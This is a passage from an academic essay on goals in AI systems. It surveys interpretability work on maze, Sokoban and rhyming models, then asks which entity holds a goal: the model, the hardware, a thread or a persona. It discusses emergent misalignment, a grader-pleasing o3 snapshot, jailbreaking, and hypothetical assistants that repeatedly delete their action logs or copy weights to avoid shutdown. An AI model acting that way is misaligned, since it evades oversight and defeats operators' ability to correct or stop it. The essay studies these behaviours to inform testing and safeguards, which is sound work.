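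Researchers can weaken a goal without finding all its parts. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with and without its cheese and took the difference between all the activations at that point in the network. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese in a test on 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. Neither vector, then, simply controls how strongly the network pursues a goal.

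### Whether tracking the cheese is wanting it

A map of where the cheese is seems more like a belief than a goal. A network trained to avoid cheese would need such a map too, and editing the map would make it run away from empty squares. Someone who wants cheese and comes to believe it is on the left will go left. The results of the one-number edit are therefore what one would expect if it changed the network's belief but not its goal. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese.

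For a representationalist, then, the map is at most part of the goal. The rest is whatever makes the network approach the marked place instead of avoiding it. Better evidence would be an edit that left the map intact but made the network move away from the cheese, or go to another object it could detect. The corner vector may not be such an edit, because the researchers made it by comparing mazes whose top right ends differ in height. It may therefore have changed how the network represents the maze, even though the corner contains no object to misrepresent.

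In a network this simple, there may be little difference between the two kinds of state. It has only used the cheese's location to move toward it, so a single state could mean both "cheese here" and "go here". The difference matters more in a system like the shop's assistant, which can use the same information about double charges to prevent them or just to count them.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

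In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning helps because boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without any built-in model of what its moves would do. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and did the same for the player's movements.

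Across the whole board, the predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plans, using levels with a short route that the network normally took and a longer one that also worked. They added the probe's direction for "never" along the short route and its direction for the first step of the long one. Edits to the last of the network's three layers made the player take the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% when the directions came from untrained probes. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

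Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar network in more detail. They found that 59 of its 96 channels directly show future moves. A high value on a square means that a box or player there will go in that channel's direction. Wiping what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%, so the network kept much of its ability after losing over half of the channels that hold its plan.

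This work also shows how a probe can be misleading. Editing the player's planned moves through the channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with only 20.7% through probes. The probes placed some weight on channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

A plan is a means to a goal, but here we can follow how the target shapes the plan. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, which leaves room for another. Something in the network therefore makes its plans bring boxes to targets and avoid walls. The maze study found where the network represented the cheese, but not what made the cheese a place to go.

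### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, so it isn't obvious that they aim at anything beyond the next token. Anthropic gives the example of a couplet in which Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The middle of the line changed too, because "like" had set up the comparison with a rabbit. In a test on 25 poems, they activated a feature for a word they chose, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Beckmann and Butlin add that attention carries the planned word forward from the line break,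 so the KV cache holds it while the model writes the line.

Under the working definition, "rabbit" looks like a means and the rhyme like the goal, since the model used another rhyme when the researchers blocked that word. But when they inserted "green" as the planned word where it didn't rhyme, the model could still end the line with it. The planned word evidently influences the line more directly than the aim of rhyming does.

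Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with each sound, subtracted one average from the other, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. After a line ending in "wing", one Google model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards the rhyme sound in "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

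Maar and colleagues also tested whether models choose the earlier words in a line to lead up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that even models with a billion weights plan this way.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test, in which the same representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that make it fit. Some models pass in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" is coming. In couplets, models often settle on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. The two studies are compatible if models usually represent the sound needed at the end of a line but adjust the earlier words only slightly to fit it.

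### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural tests with probes. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a grid written out as text and asked it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids, 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids and 66.6% on the most maze-like grids. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, so the model was probably responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout.

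The model could also pursue one thing as a means to another. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

Other grids had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. Here the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without a key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key resembles the corner of the maze, because both were associated with success in training and still attracted agents when they no longer helped. These results don't settle whether the model has a goal of collecting keys. One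 could test this by putting a wall in front of the key and seeing whether the model goes around it.

To study what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to identify what was on each square. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of the squares correctly and a non-linear one 75.7%. The non-linear probe missed many walls, but its best predictions for the positions of the player and the goal were off by less than two squares on average.

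Researchers can use the decoded maps to check whether a wrong move was right given what the model represented. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This is some evidence that the model was heading for the goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid, rather than heading for something else. The evidence isn't strong, because any map with errors will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The decoded maps also matched the model's moves less well overall (82.5%) than the real grids did (about 87%).

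The model writes out its reasoning before it moves. After the reasoning, the accuracy of the map decoded by the probes fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative, but a probe on those activations got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Probe results therefore depend on when the activations are recorded, and if a probe no longer finds the goal's location, that may only mean that the model is now choosing a step.

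Patching experiments gave a weaker result. The researchers replaced the model's activations with activations from a grid where the player or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choice only when they replaced all the layers at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. Replacing a single layer at the kind of tokens where the probes had read the map had no effect. Nobody has shown that the model relies on the copy of the map that the probes read.

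### Persona vectors and emergent misalignment

Some directions in a network affect many goals at once. Beckmann and Butlin review research on persona vectors, directions that correspond to character traits such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. Researchers found them while trying to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task changes its behaviour in unrelated situations. For example, models trained to write insecure code expressed hostility to humanity. Another model, trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, said it would invite Hitler to dinner.

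The training data was only about code, so it can't have taught these models malicious answers about medicine, politics and dinner guests. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the models could already produce such answers, and that the training shifted their activations along an existing direction that made those answers more likely. Some fine-tuning methods can do this by adding the same vector on every pass, which is equivalent to steering. In steering experiments, adding the direction made models malicious and subtracting it suppressed the malice.

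Christina Lu and colleagues looked for directions of this kind by asking models to play hundreds of roles. The activations differed most between roles close to the usual helpful assistant, such as a teacher or librarian, and roles far from it, such as a ghost or demon. They called the direction of this difference the Assistant Axis. In a long conversation about the model's own experience, its activations drifted away from the assistant end, and it began to say that it was conscious. Steering the activations back toward that end prevented this.

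Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on how such a change lasts. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted in this way and edited its KV cache, shifting the stored results for the model's own earlier words towards the assistant end. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it, although the transcript was the same. So the cache carries at least part of what keeps a model in a role, and that part can move between machines with the cache.

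A persona vector resembles the context-dependent weights in a mixture of goals, since moving along it changes which of many outcomes the model favours. It isn't itself a goal, because it doesn't specify an outcome. A developer who found a direction for malice could make the shop's assistant more or less malicious, but she couldn't tell from the direction whether a malicious assistant would overcharge customers or delete the shop's files.

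### A preference that follows the persona

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a state that represents how much a model favours an option. They gave Google's Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, recorded which task it chose to do, and calculated a score for each task from these choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations at the end of the request, and called the probe's direction the preference vector. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics absent from the probe's training data.

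A probe could do this well by recognising the sorts of task the model usually picks. To test for that, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences. When they added the instruction "You adore cheese", the model chose tasks about cheese more often, and the probe gave those tasks higher scores. They also gave the model the persona of Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty. Normally the probe rated harmless responses 4.52 points above harmful ones, but under this persona it rated the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. A comparison probe, which used a separate program's encoding of the same text, rated the harmless ones higher both with and without the persona.

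This reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations after a response. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap between harmless and harmful tasks shrank but didn't reverse.

In Gemma, the vector also controlled choices. When the researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector came from the model's default behaviour, but it worked nearly as well under six other personas. It even made Kross choose helpful tasks, so it doesn't just measure how faithfully the model follows its assigned persona.

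In the simple design with a goal slot, the vector would correspond to the score the system gives each option, not to the slot's contents. The vector shows that the model favours a task, but not what outcome the model expects from it. Two personas could give the same task a high score for opposite reasons, just as Bob and Fred might both apply for the job on the factory farm.

### One state, several states or a pattern

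Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector's direction from Gemma's activations at every token, and 98 to 99% of the model's choices stayed the same. If that vector were the only state that holds Gemma's preferences, removing it should have disrupted the choices. Yet shifting the activations along the same direction controls the choices almost completely. The simplest explanation is that other directions carry enough of the same information, as in the maze network. The researchers did find other directions that predict choices among familiar kinds of task, though only the original one works well on new topics. They also suggest that one direction out of 5,376 may be too little to matter, but that is harder to believe because deleting a random direction changed between 4 and 25% of the choices.

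It is also unclear whether other models have a single direction that controls their choices. A probe on the Qwen model predicted preferences even better than the one on Gemma, but in a pilot test with ten pairs of tasks, steering the model with it barely changed its choices. When the researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model to be a sadist, the probe from the original model barely predicted the new one's preferences. A developer who relies on such a probe to monitor a model's goals could therefore lose track of them after further training, when she would most want to know whether they had changed.

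These results fit better with a goal or preference that several states represent together. One could still count the whole collection as one state, just as the pair of chips had a single feature value. That is reasonable if the parts do one job and change together when the goal changes. It is less reasonable if researchers can edit one part while the others still represent a different target, which is probably what happened when the maze network ignored an edit.

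The Sokoban network lost a little reward for every step during training, and it prefers short routes, but this preference may not depend on any representation of the outcome. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. The network extends routes a few squares at a time, so a short route usually connects a box to a target before a longer one can, and then suppresses the longer one. An observer who says the network aims for short solutions will usually predict its moves correctly, but a researcher who looks for a state that represents shortness will probably not find one. Dennett's point about birds' wings applies here, since the network's behaviour fits a principle that nothing inside it needs to represent.

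The same network does represent where the targets are, and its routes start from them. So a single network can have one goal that depends on identifiable internal states and another, here finding short solutions, that is only a pattern in its behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues used what they had learned about how routes grow to make the network take the longer of two paths. Nobody could have predicted that from the goal of finding short solutions, however well that goal had fitted the network's behaviour until then.

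## Which entity has the goal: model, hardware, conversation or character

When Gemma took on the persona of the cruel Damien Kross, its activations began to favour harmful tasks over harmless ones. One could say that a single network changed its preferences, or that two characters with different preferences ran in turn on the same network, and the experiment fits both descriptions. The shop owner has the same choice, but she doesn't need to make it to say that "it" wants single charges. "It" could be the weights, the chips, the conversation or the helpful character that answers her messages.

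Philosophers call this the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin describe it as saying which processes in language models, and which of their outputs, belong to the same mind. The problem arises both at a single moment, such as whether two conversations on one chip involve one mind or two, and over time, such as whether whatever answered the owner's first message also answers her tenth. People who regard talk of minds as a useful fiction face it too, because they still have to decide what the fiction is about. The same is true of goals, and this section uses "bearer" for the entity that has a goal.

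### What philosophers look for in a bearer

Chalmers asks what people are talking to when they talk to a language model, and Beckmann and Butlin list the five criteria he uses to answer. The entity should process the user's messages and produce the replies. It should persist through the conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent, and they should be the same ones a theorist ascribes to it. Finally, it should be a single unified system.

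Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). For them, the entity that has a goal is whatever an observer can predict well by ascribing to it a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, as long as this doesn't divide the system into needlessly small pieces. Representationalists can accept this but also want to find the right internal states. If a user mentions an allergy and the model takes it into account twenty messages later, they would look for a representation of the allergy that was at work in both places.

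Other criteria depend on why someone is asking. Christopher Register wants to know which AI systems, if any, have interests that matter morally, so he looks for coherent desires, because it is hard to say what would benefit or harm a thing without them. Birch asks which entities could be conscious. Leonard Dung and Register argue that the answer should reflect which entity's welfare, if any, the system itself is concerned about. Lawyers would need another way of counting, because they hold individuals responsible only for their own actions.

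Persistence and coherence matter most for goals in the working sense. An entity with such a goal has to last long enough to meet an obstacle and get around it, and it can't be working equally hard against the goal at the same time. But the longest-lasting candidates tend to be the least coherent.

### The model

Some tendencies seem to belong to the weights if they belong to anything. For example, the late o3 snapshot sided with its grader on one task after another, and it had that tendency before any particular conversation began.

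Chalmers nevertheless denies that the model is what people talk to, and Beckmann and Butlin report his three reasons. A model is an abstract function, which could exist even if nobody ever ran it. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas whatever the owner is talking to keeps learning about her shop. Even when it is run, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description of its character fits. Using "the model" to mean all of its running copies together would avoid the abstractness but make its behavior even less consistent.

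Suppose a shop owner uses an AI model to bargain by email over the price of a thousand mugs, and the supplier uses the same model to bargain for him. The owner will pay up to £6 a mug and the supplier will accept £4. The model's output in one conversation pushes the price down, and its output in the other pushes it up. If a single system has both goals, it is working against itself, but if there are two systems, each is an ordinary negotiator.

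Someone who attributes the goal to the model can answer that the model has a single, broader goal, which is to help whoever is asking. Goldstein and Lederman give a similar description, which they call "HHH+0": a language model tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and otherwise pursues the goals that its prompt specifies. But they ascribe these desires to instances of the model, not to the model as a whole.

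The negotiators' beliefs are a good reason to ascribe goals to each conversation separately. A single agent that knew both limits and wanted to help the owner would offer £4 and refuse to move. The owner's assistant opens at £3 and gradually raises its offer, because it doesn't know what the supplier will accept. To predict its offers, an observer has to ascribe to this conversation its own beliefs about prices. Once the beliefs are separate, ascribing one shared goal to the two conversations no longer makes prediction easier. A general tendency to be helpful is still worth ascribing to the model, because it helps predict what the model will do in conversations that haven't started.

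### The hardware

A physical instance is particular hardware running a model over a stretch of time. Like a human body, and unlike an abstract function, it has a location, uses energy and causes things to happen. This candidate should appeal to anyone who thinks that a person remains the same person only while enough of the same physical processes continue. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* calls this view the physical criterion and points out a drawback. If a machine destroyed a traveller's atoms and built an exact replica on Mars, the criterion would imply that the traveller had died, even though the replica remembered the traveller's whole life.

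Attributing goals to the hardware gives stranger results in a data centre. When the shop's conversation moves to another server, the goal of charging customers only once now belongs to that server, although the model and the work are the same. The old server takes on the goals of the next conversation it runs. If both mug negotiations run on one chip, that chip has the conflicting goals of a low price and a high price for the mugs, just as the model does.

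*David Chalmers delivers 40th Selfridge Lecture* (Randall, 2026) reports that Chalmers asked his audience to imagine a conscious work-bot and a conscious home-bot running on the same machine. Each discusses only its own half of the user's life and has its own stream of memories. He compared them to the characters in the television series *Severance*, who cannot remember home while at work or work while at home. If the work and home halves of an employee are different individuals, he said, then so are the two bots. Someone who thinks the employee is one person with a severe memory problem can reject that premise and take the same view of the machine. In a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers says his own sympathies lie with accounts of identity based on psychological connections.

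On real clusters the mixing is much finer than this, because the chips interweave the calculations for many replies. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, supposes that each of these calculations would produce consciousness if a machine ran it alone, and asks what happens when a machine interweaves them. He draws on debates about personal identity to develop two answers, that many minds can exist interwoven on the same cluster and that the cluster can have at most one. He finds both coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

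Choosing the entity is easier for goals than for experiences. Changing the input to one conversation doesn't affect the others on the chip, so an observer can test for each goal separately by putting an obstacle in one conversation and seeing which replies change. By this test, there are a thousand sets of goals on a chip that serves a thousand users. This doesn't settle Shiller's question, since experiences might not divide up in the same way as the calculations.

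### A single forward pass

Birch thinks the only plausible candidates for consciousness in a language model are physical implementations and single forward passes. A forward pass is certainly unified, and it is too brief for the model or character to change partway through.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* also ends up at this scale, for a different reason. It describes a hypothetical developer who alternates between two companies' models at every token, and it predicts that the text would still make sense. If so, coherent text doesn't show that one lasting thing wrote it. The paper concludes that the most anyone can point to is the processing of the preceding text by whichever weights produced the next token.

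The weakness of this candidate is that a single forward pass is too short to run a test, see it fail and try something else. A reply of 500 tokens would have 500 bearers of the goal, none of which prevents a double charge on its own. If each pass takes up the goal from the one before it, then the whole sequence of passes gets around the obstacles, and the observer needs a name for that sequence.

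### Birch's persisting interlocutor illusion

In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Birch allows that a forward pass might have momentary mental states, but he thinks that no friend, partner or assistant lasts from one step of a conversation to the next. He argues that only the text of the conversation continues, and he calls the impression of a lasting companion the persisting interlocutor illusion. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may process successive steps, so a being who was present throughout would have to jump between them, always knowing where the user's next message was going.

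To show that text isn't enough, he describes a change in British medicine. Patients used to see the same doctor every time, and now they often see a different one who reads their notes. If a doctor promised to write full transcripts of every appointment so that whoever came next would count as the same doctor, no patient would accept this.

Keeling and Street reply that the two doctors differ in ways that two copies of a model don't. If the second doctor had exactly the first one's memories and dispositions, it would be much more plausible that the patient still had the same doctor. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* repairs the analogy similarly, by resetting the doctor to the same brain state each time and supplying the same history of sensory experience. The brain state corresponds to the weights and the history to the conversation.

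Keeling and Street admit that this doesn't cover every service. Some services send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, and these aren't duplicates. Birch could say the same of mixture-of-experts models, where successive tokens use different experts. On this reply alone, the companion would be real in some conversations and an illusion in others. (The point about experts is weaker than the one about separate models, since all tokens share the same attention layers.)

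Birch also makes an argument based on chance. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the internal states at one step don't determine the states at the next. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* replies by comparing this to someone who writes down a 50% chance of eating pizza, a 20% chance of playing with the dog and a 10% chance of going for a walk, and then does whatever a random device selects. The person who goes for the walk is still the person who wrote the list. The KV cache, which stores the model's earlier results, supports this reply, because picking a token adds new entries without changing the old ones.

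### Attention streams and the virtual instance

Beckmann and Butlin mainly object that Birch overlooks most of what passes between one forward pass and the next. They call the links that carry earlier results forward "attention streams". For a text of a hundred tokens, 64,000 of these streams feed a single prediction in Llama 3 70B, and together they carry about 8.2 million numbers. Some of what the streams carry also resembles a mental state. A model's plan to end a couplet with "rabbit", for example, came before the line it shaped and caused the ending it represented, much as an intention does.

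Birch could correctly answer that all 8.2 million numbers follow from the transcript and the weights, so they contain no information that those two lack. But the transcript doesn't state the plan. Somebody who reads "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" can't tell how the next line will end, while the model's later passes can use the plan directly. The contents of the streams are better evidence than their number, because many of the 64,000 may carry only non-psychological information, such as punctuation.

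These connections favour attributing the goal to the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware runs it. The two mug negotiations then have separate virtual instances, each with its own limit and goal. The owner's assistant is one virtual instance, however many other customers share its chips.

If the operator sends the cache along when a conversation moves to another server, the connections continue unbroken. If the new server has to rebuild the cache, Beckmann and Butlin say this could be described either as a new virtual instance that begins by reconstructing its predecessor's history or as the same instance continuing after an interruption. They don't choose between these descriptions, and the choice matters little for attributing goals. The rebuilt cache would contain the "rabbit" plan again, and the shop's assistant would respond to the next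 failed test as it would have on the old machine.

The view that the virtual instance has the goal is hardest to defend when the model's values change completely during a conversation. Some users cause this by jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get a model to drop its usual refusals. If the shop's assistant starts by protecting customers and ends by helping someone defraud them, the virtual instance has had two incompatible goals in one conversation. People sometimes change sides too, but after such a change the old goal is a poor guide to what the assistant will do next.

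### The thread

Many services now switch models within a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same thing, which he proposes is the thread. A thread is a series of instances in which the software gives each new instance the previous one's conversation history as context. He regards the relation between successive instances as roughly one of memory.

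The thread's main advantage is that it persists when the model changes. If the shop owner's simple questions go to one model and her coding requests to another, she can still ask "did you finish the fix?" and get a sensible answer.

How much of a goal survives the switch depends on where the goal came from. The owner's request and the shop's logs are in the transcript, so the second model will probably aim for single charges too. Plans that exist only in the cache are lost, because one model can't use another's keys and values. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a switch just after the words "His hunger". The new model has to process the text from the beginning and form its own plan, so it may finish with "habit" instead of "rabbit". A tendency to please graders comes from the first model's weights, and the second model may not share it. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation has had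 two minds in succession, at least if minds require representations.

Birch's example of the doctors is a more serious problem for threads than for copies of one model. If a human programmer took over the session, read the whole transcript and carried on with the fix, she would probably prevent the double charges, but nobody would say that she and the model had been a single mind all along. A thread can keep working to prevent double charges after such a change, just as a hospital can keep trying to cure a patient through several changes of doctor. Knowing the thread is therefore a good way to predict whether the work will continue, but a poor way to predict tendencies that nobody wrote down.

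### Characters in a conversation

Keeling and Street think Birch looked for the companion in the wrong place. On their account, a character emerges between the user and the model, rather than inside any model, as each forms a picture of what the other is thinking and makes its own behaviour easier to predict. They count characters as real patterns in Dennett's sense because characters are useful for prediction. Wilson, the volleyball in the film *Cast Away*, is different because ascribing beliefs to it doesn't help anyone predict what happens on the island, even though the stranded hero talks to it as a friend.

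Keeling and Street test their view on a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. If observers ascribe desires to the queen, they can predict that she will snap at Cadenza whenever he speaks out of turn. Yet Keeling and Street deny that the queen has a mind, because an explanation with two minds, the players', is simpler and more robust than one with four. For instance, the queen may leave the throne room abruptly because Roberta has a train to catch.

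A critic could say that the goals belong to the model, which uses the companion as a chess player uses a queen. Keeling and Street reject this and hold that the character itself has the mind. They are probably right in some cases and not in others. Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which a helpful assistant that was only playing Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, still refused harmful requests. An observer who ascribed Voldemort's goals to it would have expected it to comply. Like Roberta, the assistant had aims that affected how it played its part. When researchers induced the character more deeply, the model stopped refusing, so there was no longer an assistant behind the character whose goals would have predicted its behavior better than Voldemort's.

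### Personas as bearers

Beckmann and Butlin use this difference to distinguish roles from personas. A role is a shallow performance, and a model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. A persona is a stable, recurring profile of dispositions, such as the helpful assistant or the malicious character that appears in emergent misalignment. They propose two kinds of bearer based on personas.

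The instance-persona is the part of a virtual instance during which one persona is active. If the shop's assistant turns malicious halfway through a conversation, the conversation contains two instance-personas, each with its own fairly coherent goals. Distinguishing them makes the new behaviour easier to predict, since the malicious persona is likely to behave badly in other matters too.

Phineas Gage is a difficult case for this proposal. He was a responsible and well-liked railway worker, but became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through the front of his brain. His friends said that he was "no longer Gage", but most people think he was the same man before and after the accident. He also kept his memories. Similarly, a new persona can draw on everything in the cache from before the change, so it starts with the previous persona's plans. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this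 counts against the proposal. They answer that having the same body matters to identity in people but is a poor guide to identity in language models.

A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin raises another difficulty. They compared two versions of a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B drifted away from its assistant persona, one of which kept the model close to that persona while it wrote its replies. While the model read the user's messages, its activations were nearly the same in both versions, so a persona seems to be active only when the model is writing. If the entity that has a goal had to be active all the time, a persona with a goal would stop existing whenever the user spoke. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that the persona remains because the model is ready to return to it. This fits how people talk about goals, since they would say that a shopkeeper still wants to avoid double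 charges while asleep.

The model-persona consists of the mechanisms in a running model that produce behaviour whenever a certain persona is active, in any conversation. Chalmers uses the name "Aura" for the kind of apparently conscious companion that people write to him about. If a user who is attached to Aura loses the account and later gets the same model to take on the same character, Beckmann and Butlin find it natural to say that the user has, to some extent, got Aura back. They compare this with the television series *Pantheon*, in which a company runs several copies of a scanned engineer called Chanda at once and wipes their memories every day. No copy knows about the others, but they all seem to be Chanda.

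This proposal requires personas to have real boundaries, because otherwise nobody could tell when the same one had returned. There is some evidence that they do. Training models on bad medical advice and training them on dangerous advice about extreme sports shifted their activations in very similar directions, which may mean that both led to the same persona. Models are also hard to steer back once a conversation has pushed them into the malicious persona. But the evidence for an overall map of personas comes from one study of three fairly small models and 275 roles, so the boundaries could still turn out to be blurred.

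The mug negotiation is also a problem for the model-persona. The helpful assistant is active on both sides, so a single bearer would want the mugs to be cheap and expensive at once. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar worry about contradictory beliefs, and reply that such a mind would have many independent branches, each with its own experiences. This reply could be extended to goals, but a goal that exists only in one branch, and depends on what that branch has read, is hard to distinguish from a goal that belongs to the branch. The two sides do share values, such as honesty, and the model-persona is a better candidate for having those. If training removed every persona except the assistant, the model-persona would amount to the model.

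### Four cases

The table shows what each choice implies for the shop's conversation. "Same" means the bearer before the change is also the bearer afterwards. The second column gives the number of bearers when a thousand users each have one conversation with the same model.

| Bearer | Conversation moves to another server | One chip serves a thousand users | Model changes mid-conversation | Prompt changes the character |
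|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | One | New | Same |
| Physical instance | New | One | New | Same |
| Forward pass | New at every token | A thousand at each step | New at every token | New at every token |
| Virtual instance | Same, or a reconstructed successor | A thousand | New | Same |
| Thread | Same | A thousand | Same | Same |
| Character in the conversation | Same | A thousand | Same, if the character carries on | New |
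| Instance-persona | Same, or a reconstructed successor | A thousand | New | New for a new persona, same for a mere role |
| Model-persona | Same | One for each persona in use | New | New for a new persona, same for a mere role |

A new bearer can have the same goal as the old one. For example, changing the model creates a new virtual instance, but that instance may still have the goal of preventing double charges. A bearer can also change its goals while remaining the same entity, as when a virtual instance becomes malicious.

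### Counting goals across conversations

How a developer should interpret test results depends on which entity she thinks has the goal. Suppose she runs 1,000 conversations in which the assistant could delete the log of its own actions. It leaves the log alone in 970 of them, but in the other 30 it finds a new way to delete the log each time something blocks it.

Suppose a tester runs a model in 1,000 conversations, and in 30 of them the assistant makes determined attempts to delete logs. If the goal belongs to the model, she has found one system with a weak or inconsistent tendency to delete logs, but if goals belong to virtual instances, she has found 30 with a strong goal and 970 without it. Both descriptions fit the same observations, but they are useful for different predictions. To decide whether to release the model, she needs the rate across conversations. At 3%, a million conversations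 a day would include about 30,000 with determined attempts. To decide whether to stop a session in which the assistant has already got around two blocks, she should ignore the 3% and treat this assistant as having the goal of deleting the log.

Averaging across conversations can hide a goal that is strong within a few of them. If 30 conversations show such a goal, treating each as an isolated accident is the opposite mistake. The same weights produced all 30, so new conversations will probably show the behaviour at a similar rate unless something about those 30 prompts explains it.

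### Whether switching off a machine ends a goal

If the physical instance has the goal, switching off its machine ends that instance's pursuit of single charges. On the other accounts, the pursuit may continue, because another server can take over from the transcript. Deleting the transcript and the cache would end the virtual instance and the thread, even if the machine and the model kept running. Retiring the model would also end the virtual instance, but the thread could continue with a newer model.

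Whether anything keeps trying to prevent double charges depends on what survives, not on which of these descriptions is used. An operator who wants to stop an agent from pursuing a goal therefore has to look for everything that could restart that pursuit. If the goal came from a request, this includes the transcript, any notes the agent saved, and other sessions with the same instructions. If the goal came from training, it includes every copy of the weights.

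A model's own view of what it is could also matter. *The Artificial Self* claims that self-models, the pictures AI systems have of themselves, cause behaviour. If a model trying to avoid shutdown identifies with its weights, it might not mind the end of a conversation but might try to copy the weights elsewhere. If it identifies with the conversation, it might try to save the transcript and not care which model reads it next. These two cases would need different safeguards, whichever theory of individuation is correct.

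### Letting the answer depend on the purpose

If Matteo asks a librarian how many books the library has, she could correctly give the number of titles or the number of copies. He needs the first if he is choosing what to read and the second if he is buying shelves. Several philosophers take a similar view of language models. Beckmann and Butlin report that Max Jones and colleagues think people can count language models at different levels in different contexts, and that Murray Shanahan thinks the word "I" in a model's replies may refer to different things in different contexts. *The Artificial Self* likewise holds that human concepts such as self, intent and agent often fit AI systems badly and need careful translation.

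This approach suits goals in the working sense, because each goal is a tendency over some range of circumstances, and that range helps identify which entity has it. The goal of getting mugs for under £6 exists in one conversation, so it belongs to a virtual instance, or to a thread if a second model takes over. A tendency to please graders appears in many kinds of conversation, so it belongs to the model. A preference for harmful tasks that appears only when Gemma is playing Kross belongs to the character or persona. Attributing any of these goals to a wider entity would predict behaviour that doesn't occur, while attributing it to a narrower one would leave out some of the behaviour that was observed.

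If a goal can belong to either a model or a single conversation, a company could credit its model with every good tendency and explain away every bad one as belonging to a particular conversation. To prevent this, testers can state before they see the results which entity their claim is about and what range of circumstances it covers. A claim about the model then has to hold in new conversations, and a claim about one conversation has to hold when its circumstances change.

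Choosing the bearer of a goal according to what we want to know is less satisfactory if any of these systems can suffer. If frustrating a goal harms whoever has it, the number of victims doesn't depend on the purpose of the count, whereas a librarian can correctly count either titles or copies. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no one solution may prove clearly correct, and that language models might contain minds of several kinds at once. In that case, a choice of bearer that works for predicting what a system will do could still be the wrong one for deciding how many beings a shutdown would harm, if it would harm any.

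## Goals of many agents working together

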